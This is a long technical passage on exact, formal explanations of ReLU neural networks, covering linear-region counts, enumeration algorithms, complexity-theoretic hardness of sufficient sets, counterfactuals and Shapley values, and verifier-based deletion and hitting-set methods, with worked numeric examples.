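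The occupied regions matter most for explanations because they show how many cases share a formula. In the three-layer diabetes network, about 140 training samples share each formula on average. In the three-layer spam network, the average is below two. The roughly 920 test emails fall into 507 regions, 235 of which contain no training email, so the formula for a new email quite often applies to none of the training emails.

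Images share regions less often. For networks that take the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit directly, Barua and colleagues count between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one per sample (which implies a count over about 10,000 images). For images of clothing, the range is 4,220 to 8,678. A formula for one digit image is therefore rarely the formula for any other in the data. The regions could still be large, since two digit images usually differ in many pixels and could lie far apart.

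In the small networks that Chu and colleagues studied, the training data occupied only 78 and 23 of 1,024 possible activation patterns for the two pairs of garments, and 266 of about 4.2 million for an artificial dataset with two features. They attribute the gap to the layered structure, in which the states of earlier units largely determine the states of later ones. Part of the gap must also come from counting only the patterns that contain data.

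### Measured totals against the theoretical maximum

For deep networks, the theoretical maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, but trained networks stay far below it. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (Berzins, 2023) credits this finding to work from 2019, chiefly by Hanin and Rolnick, and reports that the number of regions in practice grows no faster than N^d / d!, where N is the total number of units and d the number of inputs. The number of layers does not appear in this expression, but d is in the exponent.

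Gaines and Bi have since counted every region in networks they trained on small artificial classification problems. These are their averages for five inputs and layers of 16 units, next to Berzins's expression and the number of conceivable patterns.

| Hidden layers | Units | Regions counted | N^5 / 5! | Conceivable patterns, 2^N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6,885 | 8,738 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 32 | 269,000 | 280,000 | 4.3 billion |
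| 3 | 48 | 1.78 million | 2.12 million | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 4 | 64 | 5.03 million | 8.95 million | 1.8 × 10^19 |

N^d / d! describes a growth rate, not a strict limit, but it comes surprisingly close here. Depth alone doesn't add regions in these networks. The formula of Charisopoulos and Maragos gives 8.3 million regions for 64 units in a single layer, more than the 5 million that Gaines and Bi counted for the same number of units in four layers.

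These low totals apply to networks with few inputs. When inputs outnumber units, little prevents the units from switching on and off independently, so a single layer of m units has all 2^m regions. Berzins cites a 2018 count by Serra and colleagues for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 22 hidden units, which took tens of hours on a server and found on the order of 10^7 regions. That figure must be rounded up generously, since 22 units allow at most 4.2 million patterns, but it suggests that the network came fairly close to its maximum.

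### Listing every region

A complete list of regions with their formulas would describe the whole network exactly. Gaines and Bi build the list by walking from region to region. At each region, they solve one linear program (an optimisation problem with only linear conditions) per unit to check whether that unit's border is a real side of the region. If it is, the region across it has the same pattern with that one unit flipped. The walk could cover the five million regions in the table, but for two networks with 128 units, one with 8 inputs and one with 10, they stopped after 8 million regions with the list unfinished.

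Berzins speeds up a different approach, which starts with the whole input range and cuts it along one unit's border after another. Earlier programs cut each region separately, so they recomputed the same corner for every region that shared it. Berzins's program keeps only the corners and the edges between them. For each unit, it runs the network on all corners, finds the edges whose ends lie on opposite sides of the unit's border, and places a new corner at each crossing. A consumer graphics card handles millions of pieces in seconds this way. Any program has to produce all the corners, and the running time grows only slightly faster than their number, so a better algorithm could gain little. Berzins nevertheless considers the method impractical above 8 inputs, even for small networks.

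Restricting the inputs to a smaller set reduces the number of on/off patterns to go through. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, push a whole set of inputs through the network and split it in two at every unit that could be either on or off. They tested this on ACAS Xu, a group of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 5 inputs and 300 units. In principle, 300 units allow 2^300 patterns, a 91-digit number. For one limited set of flight situations, the program found 338,600 patterns and went through them in 88 seconds on a laptop. An older program had needed three and a half hours for the same patterns. For another network, the program had to consider the entire input space, and it went through hundreds of millions of patterns in 99 minutes before it found a violation of the safety rule and stopped.

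Barua and colleagues cite Bak and colleagues for the statement that exact methods sometimes need days for small networks. Bak and colleagues write this about earlier verification tools, and then show how much faster a careful program can be. In *TropEx*, Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu (2021) call the number of regions "astronomically high". They avoid listing every region by extracting linear formulas "based on data", much as OpenBox does.

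### Every formula in a chosen range

An explanation can also cover a limited range of inputs, between the extremes of one formula and all of them. *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks* (Dethise and Canini, 2024) presents a method in which the user describes the range with linear conditions and gets back every formula the network uses there, along with the polytope in which each formula holds.

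Their software translates the network into a mixed-integer program, with a variable for each unit that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. A standard solver searches for an input in the range and a matching on/off pattern. The software then excludes that pattern and runs the solver again, until no patterns remain. For each pattern, the masked product gives the formula and the conditions for its region. The user can also restrict the search to inputs for which the network predicts a given class. The answer is exact for the predicted class because softmax preserves the order of the logits.

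Dethise and Canini present each slope multiplied by the width of the feature's range, or by the feature's standard deviation if the range is unbounded. The result is the change in the score over a typical range of the feature. It doesn't depend on where the feature's scale has its zero, but the user still has to accept somebody's choice of range.

The largest network Dethise and Canini describe is Pensieve, which selects the picture quality of a video stream from 25 inputs, such as recent download speeds. It has a convolutional layer of 768 units and an ordinary layer of 128. Another network, with two layers of 32 units, learned an artificial function of five features. They report that all their examples took between a few seconds and a few minutes, but give no times for individual networks. They say that a network's size is a poor predictor of running time and that the solver's running time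 has no upper limit. They rule out image classifiers and language models.

The times also depend on how small the ranges were. For Pensieve, only two of the 25 inputs varied, the download speed and the amount of video in the buffer, while the other 23 stayed fixed at their averages. For 896 units, the expression N^d / d! gives about 400,000 regions when d = 2, but it would exceed 10^48 with all 25 inputs free. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur) likewise restricts its exact decomposition to low-dimensional subsets of the input space.

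A slice can still reveal something that no single formula would. As conditions improved, Pensieve switched from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second and never selected 1,200 anywhere on the slice, although that setting was available. With the artificial function, Dethise and Canini knew which features mattered in each quarter of the slice, and they found patches where the network gave an irrelevant feature more weight than a relevant one. Each finding covers its whole slice but may not hold when the fixed inputs take other values.

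### What is a formula worth if its region is tiny?

Suppose a network turns down a loan application and the applicant receives the exact formula. If the formula holds only for changes of up to a tenth of a standard deviation, it cannot show whether a much higher income would have changed the decision, which is probably what the applicant wants to know. Dethise and Canini object to explanations of single points for this reason, calling them "too localized". The region's borders also lie where some hidden unit switches, and they need not be related to the border between the classes.

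The formula in a neighbouring region may still be similar. Two neighbouring regions differ in a single unit j, so their slopes differ only by v_j·a_j, where v_j is the rate at which the score changes with that unit's output. In the example, h2 enters the score with weight −1, so crossing its border adds (−1)·(−1, 0, 1) = (1, 0, −1) to the slopes, and the formula becomes 3·x1 + 2·x2 − x3 − 2.5. The two formulas agree on the border and differ by v_j·z_j beyond it. At x1 = 0.3 this difference is −1 × 0.1, which is the error from the start of this section.

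So the score never jumps at a border, and a unit with a small v_j hardly matters. But the slopes do jump, and in this example x3 goes from having no effect to lowering the score. After many crossings, the old formula may be useless. There is little evidence on how much formulas differ between regions of a trained network. In the two-layer iris network of Barua and colleagues, the formula for the region with the most test flowers, mainly virginica, relies on petal length and width, while the formula for the next largest region, mainly versicolor, relies on sepal length. These formulas differ substantially within one very small network, so it is safer to check for similarity than to assume it.

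A second reply is to publish the radius along with the formula. This seems like the minimum, since computing the radius takes no search. The radius also shows whether the formula can answer questions about the decision. The formula puts the nearest change of class at a distance of |f| / ‖A‖, which in the example is 1.1 / 2.83 = 0.389. This is less than the radius of 0.424, so the formula is still valid there and no closer input can have the class "no". If the radius had been 0.1, the formula would have proved only that the class doesn't change within 0.1 of the input, and finding the nearest change would have required a search across regions. Barua and colleagues report similar thresholds, such as the step that 90% of the test flowers can take without leaving their region. These thresholds would be reliable for deeper networks too if the gradient were used as the divisor.

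The remaining option is to join regions. If v_j is zero, two neighbours share one formula and can merge without loss. *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks* (2024) gives an exact algorithm that computes linear regions as unions of polytopes, which allows such mergers. Where the formulas differ, Dethise and Canini average the weights over a range, counting each region in proportion to its volume. They tested the averages by retraining networks on only the features with the highest weights. For wine quality, the error rose from 0.437 with all 11 features to 0.487 with the best five and 0.635 with the best one, so the averages picked out useful features. For credit decisions, accuracy fell from 0.740 with 24 features to 0.684 with twelve and 0.680 with one, which does not look like a success. Neither test compared these features with ones chosen by another method.

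An average over regions also loses the exactness that set the formula apart from LIME, because it is no longer the slope at any particular input. Listing every formula in the range with its borders keeps that exactness, but the reader then has to make sense of the whole list.

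## Why are some exact explanations cheap and others hard?

Computing the local affine map and its radius requires no search because the forward pass already determines which units are active. Sufficient sets, counterfactuals and Shapley values also depend on other inputs. A sufficient set depends on all inputs in a range, a counterfactual on whether a certain kind of input exists, and a Shapley value on an average over many inputs. In a network with N units, these inputs can have up to 2^N activation patterns. An algorithm may not need to check every pattern, but there is strong evidence that for most of these explanations no algorithm is fast on every network.

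### Six classes of problem

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the computation they require grows with the size of the input, which here includes the network. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) introduces readers to most of the complexity classes that matter for explanations.

- P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.
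- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such evidence.
- Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", where a program can test any one choice in any one case in polynomial time.
- #P contains counting problems, such as how many different pieces of evidence support a "yes" to an NP question.
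- NP^PP contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in more than a given share of cases?"

A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. The results below depend on this assumption or a closely related one.

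### Writing a logic puzzle into a network

Satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem, is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause in a list true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "x or y or not z" fails only when x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1, so on 0/1 inputs ReLU(z − x − y) equals 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Similarly, "not x or not y or z" becomes ReLU(x + y − z − 1). In a layer with one such unit per clause, the outputs add up to the number of failed clauses, and this sum can be zero exactly when the clauses can all be true at once.

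To turn this into a classifier, we add a second-layer unit g = ReLU(1 − failed clauses) and use the score f = g − 0.5, so that solutions get the class "yes" and all other inputs get "no". For any input with the class "no", a counterfactual exists if and only if the formula has a solution, and the empty set of features is sufficient if and only if the formula has no solution. The number of "yes" inputs equals the number of solutions. An algorithm that could quickly decide whether a counterfactual exists, decide whether the empty set is sufficient, or count the "yes" inputs for every ReLU network could therefore also quickly solve every satisfiability problem. Trying every input for a formula with 100 variables would take about 10^30 runs of the network.

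*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses a more general construction. ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x1 + … + xn − (n − 1)) computes "x1 and … and xn". These two operations are enough to build any logical circuit, so questions about ReLU networks are at least as hard as the same questions about circuits.

The clause network needs 0/1 inputs. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, setting them all to 1/2 gives every clause unit −1/2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the puzzle looks solved even if it isn't. Other constructions avoid this error. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) study whether any input in a given set leads to an output in another given set. They repaired flaws in the original proof that this problem is NP-complete, and showed that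 it stays hard when the weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves hardness for networks with one layer and one output.

Sälzer and Lange also found that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units. If the activation pattern is known, a linear program can find a suitable input in polynomial time or show that the pattern has none. When k units could be either on or off, an algorithm can check every pattern by solving 2^k linear programs. That is about a thousand programs for 10 units, but far too many to solve for 100.

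### The worst case for each kind of explanation

Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard several questions are for classifiers with 0/1 features and two classes.

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the class? | P | P | NP-complete |
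| With these features fixed, how many inputs are a "yes"? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

The linear column also describes a ReLU network as long as all the inputs stay inside one region. Sufficient sets and smallest changes are easy to find for a linear model because each feature affects the score independently of the others. To find the smallest change, a program sorts the features by how much each could lower the score, then changes them in that order, largest first, until the prediction changes. Counting is hard even for a linear model, but Barceló and colleagues show that a fast algorithm can approximate the count as closely as desired. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can do this for networks.

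With hidden units, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so sorting no longer works. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is hard by translating vertex cover into it. Vertex cover asks for the fewest points of a graph that touch every line. In a one-layer version of the idea, each point has a feature, and each line between points u and v has a unit ReLU(x_u + x_v − 1). The score is the sum of the units, and the class is "yes" when the score is positive. All features start at 1, so every unit outputs 1 and the class is "yes". Lowering either feature of a unit to 0 switches that unit off. The class becomes "no" only when every unit is off, so the smallest change is the smallest vertex cover.

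Minimal sufficient sets, which the table omits, are easier to find than minimum ones. Any set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient, so a feature that cannot be dropped now cannot be dropped after others have been removed. As *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) notes, a polynomial number of sufficiency checks is therefore enough. The deletion algorithm described in the next section needs only one check per feature, but each check is a coNP-complete problem.

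There is no such shortcut for finding a minimum set. For the spam classifier with 57 features, 57 checks are enough to find a minimal set, but there are about 43 billion sets of ten features. Solvers can rule out many sets at once, but Ignatiev and colleagues still found that minimum sets took significantly more computation, which they attribute to the problem's place at the second level of the hierarchy.

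Finding a set close to the smallest is also hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that for ReLU networks with n features, finding a set within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) of the minimum size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for any ε above 0. The result is asymptotic, but for scale, the square root of 784 pixels is 28. The paper also considers a weaker kind of sufficiency, in which features outside the set take a fixed baseline value instead of every possible value. Checking a set then takes one run of the network, and finding a minimum set drops from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to NP-complete.

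The hardness results of Barceló and colleagues already hold for networks with a few layers, so these complexity classes do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. But a finer analysis shows that, under a further assumption and for weights with few digits, finding the smallest change is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

Artelt and colleagues survey results on counterfactuals for many kinds of model and find that the problem is hard for most of them, with monotonic classifiers and decision trees among the exceptions. Nearly all the work they cover assumes 0/1 features, as does Barceló's table, although the reachability results show that continuous features don't make the basic question easy.

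### Allowing exceptions makes the search harder

Strictly sufficient sets tend to be large, because changing a small part of an image can often alter its class. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies sets that keep the class with at least a chosen probability δ, say 0.95, when the other features take random values. This allows smaller explanations, but for any δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether such a set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. The difficulty comes from both searching over sets and counting inputs to check each one. The proofs are for logical circuits, but they carry over to ReLU networks, which can simulate circuits even when all weights and constants are −1, 0 or 1.

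Sampling can replace exact counting if borderline cases don't matter. Suppose that fixing any set of features keeps the class with a probability of either at least 0.9 or at most 0.8. About 920 random inputs are then enough to tell which, with 99% reliability, however many features there are. Wäldchen and colleagues show that such a gap lowers the complexity to NP^BPP, where BPP stands for problems that a randomised algorithm solves in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

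Even with the gap, searching for a small set remains hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1 − α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any number between 0 and 1. Returning all d features is useless as an explanation, but it is never more than d times too large, and the best possible polynomial-time guarantee is barely better than that.

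Even a minimal set becomes hard to find, because fixing another feature can lower the probability of getting the same prediction. Take a classifier that returns "yes" when x1 or x2 is 1, and the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1. With neither feature fixed, three quarters of inputs get a "yes", but with x1 fixed at 0, only half do. So even if removing any single feature would disqualify a set, the set may still contain a much smaller one that qualifies, and checking each feature once is no longer enough to find a minimal set. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that finding a minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees.

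They also found that the difficulty is specific to single predictions. If a set of features only has to preserve predictions on average over a fixed dataset, adding features never makes the set worse, and an algorithm can find a minimal set in polynomial time, even for a neural network. Finding a minimal set for one prediction is still NP-hard, even when the random values come from the same dataset.

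### Exact Shapley values can count solutions

The clause network also shows why exact Shapley values are hard to compute. Let v(S) be the average score when the features in S keep their values and the rest take random 0/1 values. The Shapley values add up to the score of the input minus the average score over all inputs. In the clause network, the score is 0.5 for a solution and −0.5 for any other input. If p is the share of inputs that are solutions, the average score is p − 0.5, and the Shapley values of an input that is not a solution add up to −p. Anyone who could compute these values exactly could count the formula's solutions, so the problem is #P-hard.

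*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) cites a general proof by Van den Broeck and colleagues (2022). A later section covers the paper's algorithm for this problem. Using a single baseline input removes the need to average over random values, but there are still 2^n subsets of features. Wäldchen and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Deng and Papadimitriou that Shapley values are #P-hard to compute in general.

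### What worst-case results leave open

A hardness proof shows that no algorithm is fast on every network, assuming that P and NP differ. Some algorithm could still be fast on nearly every network that people train. The networks in the proofs have weights copied from a logic puzzle or a graph, and there is no obvious reason for training on loan applications or photographs to produce similar ones. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation and call for research into what makes a model hard to explain in practice. Boetius and colleagues likewise say that #P-hardness does not determine whether Shapley values can sometimes be computed efficiently.

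The counts of linear regions give some reason for optimism. In the limited set of flight situations described earlier, only a tiny fraction of the collision-avoidance network's conceivable on/off patterns occurred. When inputs vary only within a narrow range, most units stay either on or off throughout, and only the units that switch add cases.

Adding a little random noise to a hard network's weights does not necessarily make its predictions easy to explain. If the difficulty depended on finely tuned weights, noise should remove it, and almost every network near a hard one would be easy. Noise has a similar effect on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The method can be extremely slow on contrived problems, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that it is fast on average once small random errors are added to the numbers.

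### Random noise does not remove the hardness

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding random noise to a ReLU network's parameters does not guarantee that exact verification becomes easy. In the paper's model, an adversary picks a network, a box of inputs and a threshold. Independent Gaussian noise is then added to every weight and constant, and the results are rounded to a fine grid and limited to the range from −2 to 2. A verifier must decide, without error, whether the score stays at or below the threshold throughout the box. This amounts to checking whether the empty set of features is sufficient.

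If a verifier could do this in polynomial time on average over the noise, whatever network the adversary picked, then a randomised algorithm could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Under the standard assumption that no such algorithm exists, there is no such verifier. The theorem holds for noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, and for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per unit and original weights between −1 and 1.

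The proof needs a clause construction that also works for fractional inputs. Each of the three terms in a clause has a value t, which is x for "x" and 1 − z for "not z", and a unit ReLU(t − 1/2) with an output weight of 2/3. A fourth unit, with an output weight of −1, computes ReLU(average of the three values − 1/3). On 0/1 inputs, a clause adds 1/3 to the score if at least one term is true, and 0 if none is. Setting every feature to 1/2 now makes each clause subtract 1/6 from the score. Soltanalian proves that rounding the features to 0 or 1 never lowers the score, so the highest score in the box is a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

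The second ingredient is a 2001 theorem by Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard even to tell formulas with a solution from formulas in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. For 960 clauses, the highest score is 320 in the first case and at most 288 in the second, so a threshold of 304 leaves a margin of 16 on each side. The proof bounds how far the noise can move the score anywhere in the box, and on average this bound is below 9. The margin and the bound grow in proportion to the number of clauses m, so larger networks are no more fragile than small ones. The probability that noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8).

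However, the adversary still chooses the network, so the theorem does not predict how long a verifier takes on a network trained on data. Soltanalian also leaves open the possibility of fast algorithms when the network is monotone, when the number of features is fixed, when few units are undecided, or when training produces wide margins. The noise is also small, and in numerical tests with a standard deviation of 0.063, the encoded answers did not survive reliably even in large networks. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee based on noise alone. If verifiers turn out to be fast on trained networks, the reason is probably what training does to the weights or how narrow the ranges are.

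### Networks that are easier to explain

A network is monotone if raising a feature never lowers the score. For a "yes" prediction, the score is then lowest when every free feature has its lowest value, so a single run of the network checks whether the set of fixed features is sufficient. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of shortcut to find a minimal set in polynomial time for any monotonic classifier, using only the classifier's outputs.

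*Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* (El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks, 2022) proves that finding a minimum set is still NP-complete for monotone networks whose units jump from 0 to 1. It also claims that a greedy algorithm finds minimum sets and smallest changes in polynomial time when the units are continuous, as ReLU is. That claim is false unless P = NP, because the vertex-cover network above is monotone and uses only ReLU.

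A small example shows what goes wrong. Let the score be

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 + x3 − 1) + 0.9·ReLU(x4 + x5 − 1)

with all five features at 1, and let the class change when the score reaches 0. The algorithm ranks the features once, by how much the score falls when each is lowered alone, and then lowers them in that order. It starts with x1, which leaves x2 and x3 with no further effect, but they come next in the ranking and it lowers them anyway. It stops after x4 with four changed features, although x1 and x4 alone would have been enough.

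The algorithm's sets are still valid explanations, though smaller ones may exist. On loan data with 28 features, El Harzli and colleagues report sufficient sets of 27.6 features on average, computed in about 5 seconds. A borrower learns almost nothing from a set that includes nearly every feature. To keep the network monotone, they set every negative weight to zero after each training step. Its accuracy was 60%, compared with 65.2% for the best published model. Without such a constraint, even checking whether a network is monotone is hard. This problem is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026).

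Another option, studied in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), is to pass each feature through its own small network and add up the results. Finding the largest drop that each feature can cause is then a separate problem with one input. If a small network has a single hidden layer of m units, its output has at most m + 1 straight pieces, so the lowest point is easy to find. (Deeper networks can have far more pieces.) Sorting the features by their largest drops is then enough to find a minimum sufficient set. If the score is 1.1 above the threshold and three features can lower it by at most 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the first two can vary freely, since together they lower it by at most 0.8, and only the third has to stay fixed. However, such a network cannot represent interactions between features, such as the unit in the running example that switches on when x3 exceeds x1.

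## Which features guarantee the prediction, and what change would overturn it?

The hardness results concern the worst case, and small trained networks are often much easier. Since 2018, researchers have computed sets of features that guarantee the prediction for networks with a few dozen ReLU units, sometimes in a fraction of a second. Their programs repeatedly check whether changing only a given set of features can change the class.

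### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Let x be the input and B the set of inputs being considered, for instance all inputs with features between 0 and 1. As before, a set S of features is sufficient if every input in B that agrees with x on S has the same class as x. A set C of features is contrastive if some input in B agrees with x on every feature outside C but has a different class. That input is a counterfactual and the witness for C. A contrastive set is minimal if removing any feature from it leaves a set that is not contrastive.

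In the running example, {x1, x2} is the only minimal sufficient set over the full range. The minimal contrastive sets are {x1} and {x2}, because lowering either feature to 0 changes the class, while moving x3 alone has no effect.

Sufficient sets and contrastive sets determine each other. If S is not sufficient, some input with another class agrees with x on S, so the features on which it differs from x form a contrastive set outside S. Conversely, if a contrastive set lies outside S, changing its features can change the class while S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it is a hitting set of the contrastive sets, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each of them. The minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. Here, the only minimal set that hits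 both {x1} and {x2} is {x1, x2}. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derived this duality from an older result about contradictory lists of constraints.

If each feature can move by at most 0.5, then x1 can fall to 0.5, x2 can fall to 0.3 and x3 can rise to 0.9. Moving only one feature leaves the score at 0.1 or above, so no feature can change the class alone. But x1 and x2 can change it together, and so can x1 and x3, so the minimal contrastive sets are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. A sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each of these, so the minimal sufficient sets are {x1} and {x2, x3}.

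A feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022). Over the full range, x3 belongs to neither kind of set, but with the limit of 0.5 it belongs to both. Narrowing the range can therefore make an irrelevant feature relevant.

### How a program answers one question

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a set. A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. To check whether S is sufficient, the verifier fixes the features in S, lets the others vary, and looks for an input that the network classifies differently. If it proves that no such input exists, S is sufficient.

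One way to do this is to rewrite the network as a mixed-integer program, as Ignatiev and colleagues did in 2018. Suppose a unit receives a·x + b. The program gives it an output y, a second number s that absorbs any negative part, and a switch t:

y − s = a·x + b, with y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and t either 0 or 1

if t = 1, then s = 0

if t = 0, then y = 0

When t = 1, the unit is on and y equals what it receives. When t = 0, the unit is off, y is 0, and the unit receives −s, which cannot be positive. The rest of the network is linear and goes into the program unchanged. To check {x1} in the example with the limit of 0.5, we set x1 = 1, let x2 range from 0.3 to 1 and x3 from 0 to 0.9, and add the condition 2·y1 − y2 − 0.5 ≤ 0 for the class "no". The solver finds no solution because y1 is at least 0.3 and y2 is always 0. With more than two classes, the solver has to rule out each rival class.

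Some solvers accept the two "if" rules directly. The rules can also be written as y ≤ U·t and s ≤ −L·(1 − t), where L (negative) and U (positive) are lower and upper limits on the unit's input. Tight limits make the search faster. If L is positive or U is negative, the unit's state is known, so it needs no switch.

Bound propagation computes lower and upper limits on each unit's output, layer by layer. Sometimes these limits are enough to settle whether the prediction can change, but they can also be too loose. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the score 1.1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic puts the score between −0.9 and 1.1, which doesn't rule out a negative score. The score actually never falls below 0.1, because the two units are never active together. Interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds each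 unit separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x.

Better methods, including the widely used CROWN and DeepPoly, bound each unit by a linear function of the inputs. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two bounds sum to 1, so the score is at least 0.1, which completes the proof. In larger networks, linear bounds also become loose, and a positive score may have a negative lower bound.

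Branch and bound then splits the problem into cases. Even with plain intervals, one split is enough in this example. If the first unit is on, x is at least 0, so the second unit is off and the score is 1.1 − x, which is at least 0.1. If the first unit is off, the same reasoning applies to the second unit. In the general procedure described by De Palma and colleagues, the verifier searches for a counterexample and computes bounds. If neither decides the question, it splits on a unit whose state is still unknown and repeats the process for both cases. A linear program can decide any case in which every unit's state is known, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. Verifiers therefore usually have a time limit and may return "unknown".

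These proofs also depend on computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. In their 2026 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues counted a change of class only if the rival class's score was higher by at least 0.0001. Their solver's proofs therefore don't rule out a rival class winning by less. This rarely matters, but it means a result described as exact can still depend on a small tolerance.

### When the local formula gives the nearest counterfactual

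Finding the nearest counterfactual can be much easier than checking a sufficient set. In the example, the local formula puts the class boundary at 2·x1 + 2·x2 = 2.5. The closest point on it comes from moving straight against the slopes:

x − (f / ‖A‖²)·A = (1, 0.8, 0.4) − (1.1 / 8)·(2, 2, 0) = (0.725, 0.525, 0.4)

This is the nearest change of class from before. It is 0.389 away, within the region's radius of 0.424, so we don't need to search. With several classes, we can repeat the calculation for each rival class, using the difference between its score and the predicted class's score and the difference between their rows of A, and take the shortest distance.

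If the shortest distance is larger than the radius, a solver must search for the smallest change that satisfies the encoded network and the condition for another class. The problem stays linear if distance means the largest change in any feature or the sum of the changes, but Euclidean distance adds a quadratic term.

### One query per feature

The deletion algorithm finds a minimal sufficient set of features. It starts with every feature fixed, then frees them one at a time in some order. At each step it queries the verifier to check whether the predicted class can change when all the freed features vary. If it can't, the newly freed feature stays free; otherwise the algorithm fixes that feature again permanently. This takes one query per feature, though each query may cover several rival classes.

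The next table shows the example worked through in two orders, with changes of up to 0.5. Each number is the lowest score the free features can produce.

| Step | Order x1, x2, x3 | Order x3, x2, x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free x1: 0.1, stays free | Free x3: 1.1, stays free |
| 2 | Free x1 and x2: −0.5, fix x2 | Free x3 and x2: 0.1, stays free |
| 3 | Free x1 and x3: −0.3, fix x3 | Free all three: −0.9, fix x1 |
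| Result | {x2, x3} | {x1} |

Both results are minimal, but one is twice as large as the other. The order in which features are freed matters because freeing one can lower the lowest possible score, leaving less margin for freeing others. Freeing x1 first lowers that score to 0.1, so also freeing either of the other features could change the prediction.

For the same reason, a program cannot test each feature separately and then free all the ones that passed. In this example all three would pass, but freeing them together allows the class to change. Boumazouza and colleagues also point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

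In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues found that the order in which they removed pixels affected the explanations for small networks that distinguished two handwritten digits. When they removed pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the explanation kept the bottom of the image. Starting with pixels far from the centre, or with dark pixels, produced quite different explanations. All were correct, but they conceded that explanations from the corner-to-corner order might not give users any reasonable hint about why the network predicted the digit.

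Each query that fails also produces a counterfactual. In the first order above, freeing x1 and x2 gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), which has the class "no", so x2 has to stay in the explanation. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) returns one of these counterfactuals for every feature in the explanation without extra computation.

### Minimum sets from counterexamples

The duality gives a method for finding a minimum set, though it takes more than one pass. The 2018 program keeps a list of contrastive sets, computes a smallest set of features that includes at least one from each, and uses the verifier to check whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the program uses the counterexample to add another contrastive set to the list.

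In the example with the limit of 0.5, the list starts empty, so the first proposal is the empty set. The verifier might return (0.5, 0.3, 0.9), which changes all three features, so the next proposal must contain at least one of them. If the program picks x2, the verifier returns (0.5, 0.8, 0.9), which adds {x1, x3} to the list. If the program then tries x3, the verifier returns (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), which adds {x1, x2}. Only x1 is in all three sets, and the verifier confirms that it is sufficient. No smaller set is sufficient, because it would not rule out every known counterexample.

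*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that this approach is often more efficient than computing minimum explanations directly, even though finding a smallest hitting set is itself NP-hard. The approach can still take an exponential number of rounds.

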